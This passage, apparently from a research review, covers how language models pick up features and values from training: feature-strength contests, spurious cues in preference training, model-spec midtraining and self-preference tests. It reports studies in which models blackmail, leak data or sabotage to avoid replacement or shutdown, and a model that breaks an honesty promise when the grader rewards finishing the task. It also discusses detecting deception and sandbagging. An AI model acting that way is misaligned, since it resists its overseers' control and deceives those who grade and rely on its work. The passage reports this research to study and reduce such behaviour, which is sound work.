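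The agents also kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the new target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent that already values dishes might therefore learn little about cheese from further training with cheese on a dish. These rankings could still come from a simple attraction to certain shapes and colours, so they do not show that the agents plan.

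A move away from the goal can still be goal-directed if the agent is mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations in tasks without keys. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the reconstructed grid. This result is weak evidence about what caused any particular error, because the probe located the agent and the goal only approximately, and editing activations at single layers did not change the model's moves.

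## Fine-tuning contests between two features that always occur together

Brown and Young could predict which of two objects an agent would choose by giving each object a score. A study published in August 2026 did much the same for features of text. The researchers trained a language model to sort passages that differed in two ways, then checked which difference it had learned. Most of the features they tested are not identifiers, but the same contest arises whenever an identifier always accompanies the feature a developer cares about.

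### Two cells for training, two for testing

In the study's main example, every training passage is either Spanish text with code in it, labelled X, or English prose, labelled Y.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

The rules "Spanish means X" and "code means X" both give the right label for every training passage. They conflict on Spanish prose and English code, and the fine-tuned model labeled those passages by language.

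The researchers listed 37 features with two values each, such as confident or hedged, formal or casual, truthful or containing a lie. For 663 pairs of features, they could produce passages with all four combinations of values. They ran each pair twice, training on two of the combinations the first time and the other two the second time, which made 1,326 contests. Nearly all used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right features.

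Each contest compared two ways of building a classifier. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights until it answers with the right letter, while a linear probe reads activations averaged over the passage.

### One strength per feature

Let *A* be the language and *B* the presence of code. The score for a contest is

*D*(*A*, *B*) = ½ [ln(*p*(X)/*p*(Y)) on Spanish prose + ln(*p*(Y)/*p*(X)) on English code],

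where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. A positive score means that it follows the language, and a negative score means that it follows the code. If a classifier gave odds of 400 to 1 for X on Spanish prose and 55 to 1 for Y on English code, the two logarithms would be about 6 and 4, and the score would be 5 nats (units of natural logarithm).

The researchers then assumed that every feature has a single strength *s* and that

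*D*(*A*, *B*) ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*).

If language beats code by 5 nats and code beats hedging by 3, language should beat hedging by 8. In a test of this, feature strengths fitted to all pairs but one correctly predicted the winner of the missing pair 92.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in length, topic or paragraph layout predicted the winner hardly better than chance.

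Which feature the model learned in fine-tuning depended partly on how the two were paired, which a single number does not capture. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs ended with a model that gave the same letter to almost every passage.

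A human designed the study's experiments, but AI systems ran them, including an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and worries most about how the passages were generated. The broad ranking of features is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

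### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, a short calculation explains why one number per feature works so well. Suppose a passage's average activation is a base vector *m*, plus *a* if it is Spanish or minus *a* if it is English, plus *b* if it contains code or minus *b* if it does not. The two training classes then have the averages *m* + *a* + *b* and *m* − *a* − *b*. A linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights reads roughly along the line between these averages, which has the direction *a* + *b*, and puts its boundary at *m*. Spanish prose lies at *m* + *a* − *b*, so its score is proportional to

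(*a* − *b*)·(*a* + *b*) = |*a*|² − |*b*|².

English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe follows the language if |*a*| is larger than |*b*|. A feature's strength is therefore roughly the squared size of the difference it makes to the activations. With sizes of 3 and 2, the language would be stronger by 9 − 4 = 5. The cross terms cancel, so the result holds even if the two features change the activations in similar directions.

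Real features do not add up this neatly, but the measured differences predicted the probes' strengths well, even for unusual cases such as a random string of characters or text in capitals.

The calculation does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the activations. The rank correlation between a feature's strength in fine-tuning and its activation difference was 0.63 when the researchers averaged activations over the passage, and 0.85 when they used only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. This may be because attention lets a fine-tuned model pick out a short mark anywhere in the passage, whereas averaging dilutes it. The researchers could not confirm that explanation. The correlation between the feature rankings from probing and fine-tuning was only 0.63, so a probe is an unreliable guide to what fine-tuning on the same data would teach a model.

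### Signatures, planted strings and lies

The strongest features included the language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits), both of which affect the whole passage. At most eight of the 37 features resemble identifiers: a planted ordinary word, a made-up word, a random string, a fixed opening sentence, a fixed closing sentence, an author's initials at the end, a particular emoji, and a passing mention of one city rather than another. Inserted marks like these tended to be much stronger in fine-tuning than expected from their activation differences. None stood for an entity with its own history of outcomes, such as a drug or a hospital, so these contests show how readily a model uses a mark, but not how readily it builds a lookup.

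Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest features. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every layer the researchers probed. In one contest, a classifier trained to separate emotional lies from unemotional truths grouped an unemotional passage about tides with the truths, even though every sentence in it was absurdly false.

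Developers who want to detect a behaviour such as deliberate underperformance on tests may have few natural examples of it and generate more with a special procedure. If the procedure leaves a recognisable trace, a classifier trained on those examples may learn to detect the trace and miss the behaviour when it occurs elsewhere. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes for deception pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers.

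Independent work confirms that a small mark can strongly steer a fine-tuned model. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. They inserted a date into every training film review of one class, and then into all 25,000 test reviews. The model assigned 24,686 of the test reviews to the class that had carried the date in training. When they put the date in the other class's training reviews instead, the model assigned 24,488 test reviews to that class.

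The effect was much smaller when only half of the class carried a mark, because the model then had to learn something about the reviews themselves. Accuracy was 3.6 to 4.2 points higher on reviews with the mark than on those without it when the mark was a date, and 0.7 to 3.0 points higher when it was a country name. Even a model with 24 billion parameters showed a 12.3-point difference after training with more dates per review.

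*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) compared a cue that resembles an identifier with one that changes the whole text. In one version of a set of film-review sentences, positive examples began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". In the other, negative examples were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The cue was present in 99% of the training data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two small models lost when the cue was absent from the test.

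| Model | Capitals | Speaker label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39 | 15 |

Probes could read the speaker label easily, yet removing it did less damage than removing the capitals. This agrees with the feature-strength study, where whole-text features ranked high, although Singh used a single random seed. It is also compatible with Sekhsaria and colleagues' finding that a date had near-total control, because they put the date in conflict with the review, whereas Singh removed the marks.

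Models do not always prefer the more superficial feature. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), GPT-3 models strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation when both predicted the label equally well in a few prompt examples. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), small models trained on little text usually preferred surface features to grammatical ones, but some architectures showed the opposite preference for certain pairs of features. Like Scimeca and colleagues' results for images, these findings suggest that models have stable preferences among cues, and that the order of preference depends on what the model has already learned.

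### From labels to behaviour

The researchers also tested whether the same feature would win when they trained models to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, rather than just label them. For example, a model might learn to answer one kind cheerfully and the other gloomily. On unfamiliar combinations of the features, the behaviour followed the same feature as the label classifier in every pair with a clear winner. On a scale from −1 (always the other feature) to +1 (always the classifier's feature), the average was 0.80. For safety-related behaviours, it was 0.83 for refusing requests, 0.60 for caution and 0.56 for disclosure.

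The ranking also held in four other models, from three families and with up to 32 billion parameters. The correlations were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. Putting the examples in the prompt instead of changing the weights produced a similar ranking, but the margins were about one-sixth as large. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, likewise found that planted cues did not carry over through examples in the prompt in models that process images and text.

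Larger models are somewhat less worrying. Every safety-related feature was stronger when fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B than when fine-tuning the small model. Harmfulness gained the most and became competitive with other features, but lying and sycophancy remained weak.

In these behavioural tests, the winning feature determined *when* a model was cheerful or refused a request. The model learned a condition for a behaviour, which does not show that it values the feature or would try to bring it about. The tests also used an earlier list of 21 features and mostly left out close contests.

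### The same contest in preference training

Preference training comes closer to teaching a model what to aim for, because people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Some developers first train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. When the better answers in the training comparisons also had a certain style, reward models learned the style features that had won the labelling contests. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The same features won under DPO as under ordinary fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.80 and 0.81 respectively on the scale from −1 to +1.

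Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why DPO learns unwanted features at all. They analyse a simplified model that gives each feature a weight. Take two features, accuracy and length, and record each as +1 if the preferred answer has more of it and −1 if it has less. Let μ(acc) and μ(len) be the averages of these numbers over all comparisons, and κ the average of their product. If the model's preferences are still mild, training ends with a weight on length of

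θ(len) = (2/β) · (μ(len) − κ·μ(acc)) / (1 − κ²),

where β is a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the preferred answer is more accurate in 60% of comparisons and, independently, longer in 55%. Then μ(acc) is 0.2, μ(len) is 0.1 and κ is 0.02. Length gets a weight of 0.096·(2/β), and accuracy, by the same formula with the two features exchanged, gets 0.198·(2/β). The model therefore gives length about half as much weight as accuracy. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not reduce the weight on length, because the averages stay the same.

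If the preferred answer is always more accurate, μ(acc) is 1 and κ equals μ(len), so the formula gives length zero weight, however often longer answers win. But if the preferred answer is also always longer, κ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Any split of the weight between accuracy and length then fits the data, as in all the feature-strength contests.

In that case, the outcome depends on the size of the features. If the accuracy difference has size *a* and the length difference has size *b*, gradient descent changes the two weights in proportion to *a* and *b*. When a more accurate answer is then compared with a longer one, accuracy has an advantage proportional to *a*² − *b*², just as for the probe. Real language models also change their features during training, so this can explain only part of what they learn.

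### Changing the winner

A developer who knows the intended feature can name it in the training prompt. The researchers tried prompts that described one feature and told the model to ignore everything else. Fine-tuning with these prompts usually moved the model towards the named feature, and in the 27-billion-parameter model it worked well even for lying. The prompts hardly moved the probes, because the instruction changed the model's answer but not how the model represented the passage.

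Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their deception probes' performance. This need not conflict with the feature-strength study's result, because they trained their probes on the contrast between two instructions, while the feature-strength study gave every passage the same instruction.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that if every training example contains the same prompt, a model can learn a behaviour that depends on that prompt. A classifier trained with an instruction that names a feature might therefore return to the stronger feature without that instruction.

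Exaggerating the losing feature, for example by making every sentence a lie, moved fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58% of close contests, but not those with margins of 10 nats or more. Probes moved by 0.22 nats, which reversed only one of their 663 contests.

Counterexamples are a more direct remedy. The researchers added passages from the two test cells and labelled them by the weaker feature; for example, they labelled English code X. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data, for both probes and fine-tuning, although the thresholds reported for the maze experiments are shares of levels. If this holds more widely, a few hundred well-chosen counterexamples could be about as useful in a large dataset as in a small one.

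Developers can often find only one kind of counterexample, so the researchers trained on three cells and tested on the fourth. In the main example, this would mean adding Spanish prose labelled Y, so that "Spanish means X" no longer fits. Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the model labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the unwanted feature had been more than about 12.7 nats stronger before the change. Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the competing feature was leetspeak, adding the third cell had almost no effect.

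Three cells are still consistent with both "code means X" and "Spanish code means X and everything else means Y", and the second rule mislabels English code. A developer who wants a lie detector to work on a new source of text would therefore do better to include both truths and lies from several sources than to add only truths from the source that supplied the lies.

For preference training, Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in an unwanted feature such as length. Each answer counts as the winner half the time. Any weight the model puts on length makes it wrongly confident about these pairs, so training reduces that weight. The weight on accuracy has no effect on the pairs. In experiments with language models, ties reduced reliance on the unwanted feature without lowering accuracy on familiar kinds of data.

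Some ties help more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that the push from a tie is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the margin by which the model currently prefers one answer to the other, so a tie teaches the model nothing if it is already indifferent. Training on the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, achieved about the same improvement as training on randomly chosen ties, but required fewer of them. To make the ties, however, a developer must know which feature is unwanted and be able to change it without affecting the quality of the answer.

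## Teaching a language model a value from examples that fit several

Ties and counterexamples help only if a developer can produce cases where the intended feature and the unwanted one lead to different answers. The examples meant to teach a value such as honesty may fit too many other values for a developer to rule out each one this way. A developer can instead leave the examples ambiguous and first train the model on text that explains them.

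### Cream cheese and two reasons for liking it

Suppose a developer trains a model to say that it prefers cream cheese to Brie, and to state similar preferences about other cheeses. These answers are consistent with a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or a taste in cheese alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which of these a model would learn. A *model spec* is a developer's description of how its model should behave, and *midtraining* is a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on example conversations.

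Researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, one justifying them by affordability and the other by American culture. They generated varied documents discussing each spec and continued pretraining a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese and tested them on unrelated subjects.

The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible items in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents and ordinary instruction training, but no cheese conversations, showed the same preferences more weakly. The cheese conversations were the same for both copies, so they alone could not have caused the difference between them.

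The idea has a precedent in games. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for picking the odd one out among several objects. In training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once. In later tests, each feature singled out a different object, and agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents that had also learned to predict a sentence explaining each choice by a single feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although their rewards had never favoured it over the others.

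### Whether documents change what the examples teach

A model trained on pro-American documents may become more pro-American whether or not it then learns about cheese. To show that the documents change what the cheese conversations teach, researchers need four versions of the model: one with both kinds of training, one with each kind alone and one with neither. If *T* is how strongly a version expresses the value, the quantity of interest is

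*T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither).

Suppose a model picks the affordable item 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the cheese conversations alone, and 55% with the documents alone. If the two effects add up, a model trained on both will pick it 60% of the time, and the formula gives zero. If that model picks it 75% of the time, the formula gives 0.15, which means the model learned something from the combination that it didn't learn from either part alone.

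In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated this quantity. Bold marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **0.160** |
| Gemma | **0.115** | **0.043** |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
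| Mistral Nemo | **0.199** | 0.010 |
| Granite | **0.084** | **0.062** |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, and a seventh, Gemma's for America, is marginally positive. The effect is small and inconsistent. Llama has the largest effect for America and none for affordability, and Mistral Nemo has the reverse. In Llama and OLMo, training on the affordability documents and then the cheese conversations did no better than training on the cheese conversations alone.

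A positive result can also be misleading. OLMo was more pro-American with the documents alone than with both the documents and the cheese conversations. The formula still gave 0.092, so without the documents, the cheese conversations must have made OLMo less pro-American by more than 0.092. The documents reduced that decline, but they didn't make the cheese conversations teach OLMo to be pro-American.

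Baines and colleagues used one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the materials, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. The original finding may well hold for the original model and materials, but the repetition shows that a developer could not rely on it holding for another model.

### From cheese to self-preservation

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem in which a model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it. The model could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explains why a fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

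The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges with a user, without email or other tools. The main comparison method used the same kind of conversations, including written reasoning, but no documents. It follows the first stage of *deliberative alignment*, a method for training models to reason about their rules. The table shows the percentage of harmful actions, with Baines and colleagues' new measurements of the same models in brackets.

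| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68 (67) | 54 (51) |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48 (48) | 14 (14) |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 (3) | 7 (11) |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the conversations had already removed most of the harmful actions, and the documents lowered the rate by only another 3 to 7 percentage points.

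The advantage also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero harmful actions without any documents. The documents may mainly reduce the number of conversations needed, or the test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference.

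Another experiment tested whether explanations help more than other added detail. It compared three specs based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third was as long as the second but split each rule into many narrower ones. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour. They also made models less likely to reinterpret their safety rules to justify a harmful act, and explanations reduced this more than narrower rules did. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with narrower rules.

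### Training near the test or training on reasons

Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when given an incentive.

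They first tried the obvious remedy, generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training the model on responses that resisted the temptation. In a second version, they told the model that wrote the responses to think carefully about ethics, then removed this instruction before training. These responses reached the same decisions but discussed the values behind them. In the last dataset, a user rather than the model faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to a model spec.

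| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good decisions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the best evidence that reasons matter, because the decisions are the same in both. But the instruction could have improved the responses in other ways too. The same doubt applies to the advice dataset. Its most important step was to have Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and omitting that step raised the misalignment rate to 19%. Rewriting can make answers clearer and more careful as well as better reasoned.

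Kutasov and colleagues then used a broader automated assessment that did not resemble the training dilemmas. Training on the dilemmas, even with 85 million tokens, did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. As with random and cold splits, good results on new cases of a familiar kind did little to predict results on unfamiliar ones.

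In another set of experiments, training on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, part of the original problem was an unfamiliar format. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and adding tool descriptions to such chats gave a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

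### Why other laboratories found less

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, OpenAI reported less encouraging results. It had tried to repeat the findings of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and training on documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. OpenAI used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

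On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the good and bad documents had about the same effect, and both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the one without them. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently. If so, the benefit doesn't come from the model adopting the values of the AIs in the documents.

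In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the methods of Li and Kutasov's groups to Gemini 3 Flash and got results between theirs. Training on conversations that demonstrated the desired traits improved the model's results on all four of the team's safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests, and often added to the effect of the conversations. But the team spent weeks getting no positive results from documents, and its early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them.

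| Study | Content of the documents | Later training | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec's principles and the reasons for them | Conversations that follow the spec | Large in one model, small in another |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs | General chat, with harmlessness training in some runs | Large, and lasting in those runs |
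| Google DeepMind | Gemini showing the desired traits | Conversations that show the traits | Positive on most tests |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Small beyond similar questions |

The amount of text can't be the main explanation, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, roughly eight times as many as Li and colleagues. The later training is a more plausible explanation. In Li and colleagues' safety experiment, documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents and conversations together, and OpenAI's models had no conversations that demonstrated good behaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues got a large effect even though their later training was mostly general chat, so the content of the documents probably matters too. A model can learn little about how it should behave, or why, from a story in which an invented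 AI behaves well.

The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. Blackmail was one of the two conversation tests in which OpenAI's documents made a substantial difference, and the only one in which the good documents worked better than the bad ones. Both Li's and Kutasov's groups relied heavily on blackmail and similar scenarios. Timing is a third possible explanation. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), small models trained on texts about their intended character from the start of pretraining showed 65% and 75% agreement with their constitution's ranking of values. Models trained with other methods reached only 28 to 32%. The studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show which matters most.

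A value can also spread widely from rewarded behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, without first training it on documents explaining them. The trained model did better than a comparable model on 44 of 53 other tests. Training only on conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating in unrelated areas.

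### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly midtraining fixes a value, using a task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented shipping world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had less work and never mentions cost. The other describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favoured.

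On voyages where the principles disagreed, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents. After training on the documents about cost, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is a much stronger version of the cheese result. But when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured the opposing principle, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time and chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In the charter case, 2% of the fine-tuning examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. In the contests between text features, a small number of counterexamples could also change which feature a model learned.

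The model that had stopped following the charter still described it correctly in conversation and still said it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often as before. Asking the model about its values would therefore not have revealed the change.

The documents' effect was less fragile in the safety experiment. Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 with 2% of the conversations rewritten to oppose the spec. The model then took harmful actions in 31% of tests if it had trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. When 20% of the conversations opposed the spec, the version trained on the documents was back at the original model's rate of 67%. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations opposed the spec.

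The type of later training also mattered. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter from memory but still picked the cheapest crew.

Midtraining is also supposed to cover situations that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on clear examples of five of the charter's seven clauses. The midtraining documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

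In a second setting, the documents described eight rules of an invented programming language, "Python 4". Fine-tuning on four of the rules raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of them from 76% to 91%, but its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. If the model had learned to follow the whole description, its use of all eight should have risen. Such arbitrary rules may be a harsh test, because nothing connects them as a moral principle might. Most of these results also come from a single training run per condition.

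Training a model on documents first can limit the spread of some behaviors without stopping others. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models read documents about a special tag during midtraining and were then trained on bad advice marked with that tag. The habit of giving bad advice spread less to untagged conversations, while harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German, still spread. Adding an explanatory instruction to the training prompts was simpler and worked better overall.

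### Predicting which other values will change

A developer who teaches a model one value would like to know in advance which others it will affect. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured these effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four models on each of 49 values, using two training methods, and tested every copy on all 66 with 11,188 situations in which two values support different actions.

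Let *a* be how well the original model follows a value, from 0 to 1, and *a*′ how well it does so after training on another value. The effect is

(*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

If training on honesty raises a model's score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to 1, so the effect is 0.5. If the score instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the model loses half of its original score, so the effect is −0.5.

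The researchers then tried to predict these effects from how similar each pair of values is. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The researchers also had the model produce answers that supported each value and answers that opposed it, and measured the difference in its activations. Comparing these differences between values gave a correlation of 0.45. A similarity measure could have reached at most about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

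The contrast suggests that a model's values do not group as a person reading the spec would expect. Two values may have closely related definitions but lead the model to behave differently, and the effect of training depends on the behaviour. A correlation of 0.45 is too low to replace testing the trained model, but it has some practical use. When Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values, the sets with more similar activations produced models that better resisted attempts to derail them (correlation 0.43). Similarity of descriptions was again not significantly related to the outcome.

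It is easier to predict how *far* a given behaviour will spread once someone has measured it in a few models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice in one area, such as medicine, and measured unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. If *p* is the rate in the training area and *q* the rate elsewhere, then

Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(*p*),

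where Φ⁻¹ stretches out rates near 0% and 100% so that the relationship becomes a straight line. For medicine and home repairs, one line fitted models of several families and sizes closely (*R*² = 0.97). Changing the learning rate or penalising large weights mostly moved a model along the line. Training only three late layers made the line flatter than training three early ones, so models could learn the unsafe medical advice with less effect elsewhere. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. The same examples can therefore teach a narrower or broader habit depending on where in the network the learning takes place.

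### A reason or a broader proxy

The cheese model that prefers affordable art has learned more than a preference among cheeses, but this doesn't show that affordability is why it prefers cream cheese. It might have learned two separate preferences, one for cream cheese and one for things that people usually call affordable. Questions about art and transport can't distinguish these possibilities, because both predict the same answers.

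A test that breaks the usual link between type of cheese and price could show whether a model learned to prefer cheaper cheese or only certain kinds of cheese. Suppose a shortage makes cream cheese far more expensive than Brie, and an unfamiliar cheese with an aristocratic French name is the cheapest in the shop.

| What the model has learned | Cream cheese or Brie after the shortage | The cheap cheese with the grand name |
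|---|---|---|
| A list of favourite cheeses | Cream cheese | No clear preference |
| A liking for things with a cheap image | Cream cheese | Avoids it |
| A preference for low prices | Brie | Chooses it |

Any model might switch to Brie because the question draws attention to the price. The model with the America documents provides a control. It should keep choosing cream cheese after the shortage, but switch to Brie if told that cream cheese is really French and Brie American. If each model switches only when its own reason for choosing cream cheese stops being true, attention to the prompt is no longer a good explanation.

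Even then, affordability could be a proxy for something else. A model might favour affordable things because it expects its developer, or whatever scores its answers, to approve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training two copies of a model on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. They used documents because a model that reads such a claim in its prompt may doubt it or suspect a test.

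They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. The models had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they said that it rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what the documents said the grader rewards, and this dependence grew during training.

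The late version would have looked reliable on an ordinary honesty test with a grader that rewards honesty. The same could be true of a model that has learned to explain its good behaviour well, if graders like explanations. Højmark and colleagues' method can detect this proxy because they knew which belief to change. For a value such as concern for a user's welfare, researchers would first have to guess what else the model might be tracking, such as the user's approval, the grader's approval or the wording of the spec. They would then have to find a case in which tracking that would lead to different behaviour than concern for the user's welfare.

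## Preferences that follow a name in released language models

Højmark and colleagues could retrain copies of a model to find out what its honesty depended on. Researchers who study a released commercial model usually cannot retrain it, so they change its prompt instead. Many use a form of renaming test, changing only the name of a model, company or country. A "preference" in these studies is a pattern in the model's answers and does not imply that the model feels anything.

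### Self-preference and the stated name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the main task, the model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good words ("love", "peace") and bad words ("hate", "war"). It must write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of words for which the model writes its own name after a good word or the rival's name after a bad one. An even split scores 0.5.

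On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98 against each rival. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the distance from 0.5 in standard deviations) ranged from 1.1 to 5.2, and psychologists call 0.8 large. These values are high partly because a model's answers vary little between queries.

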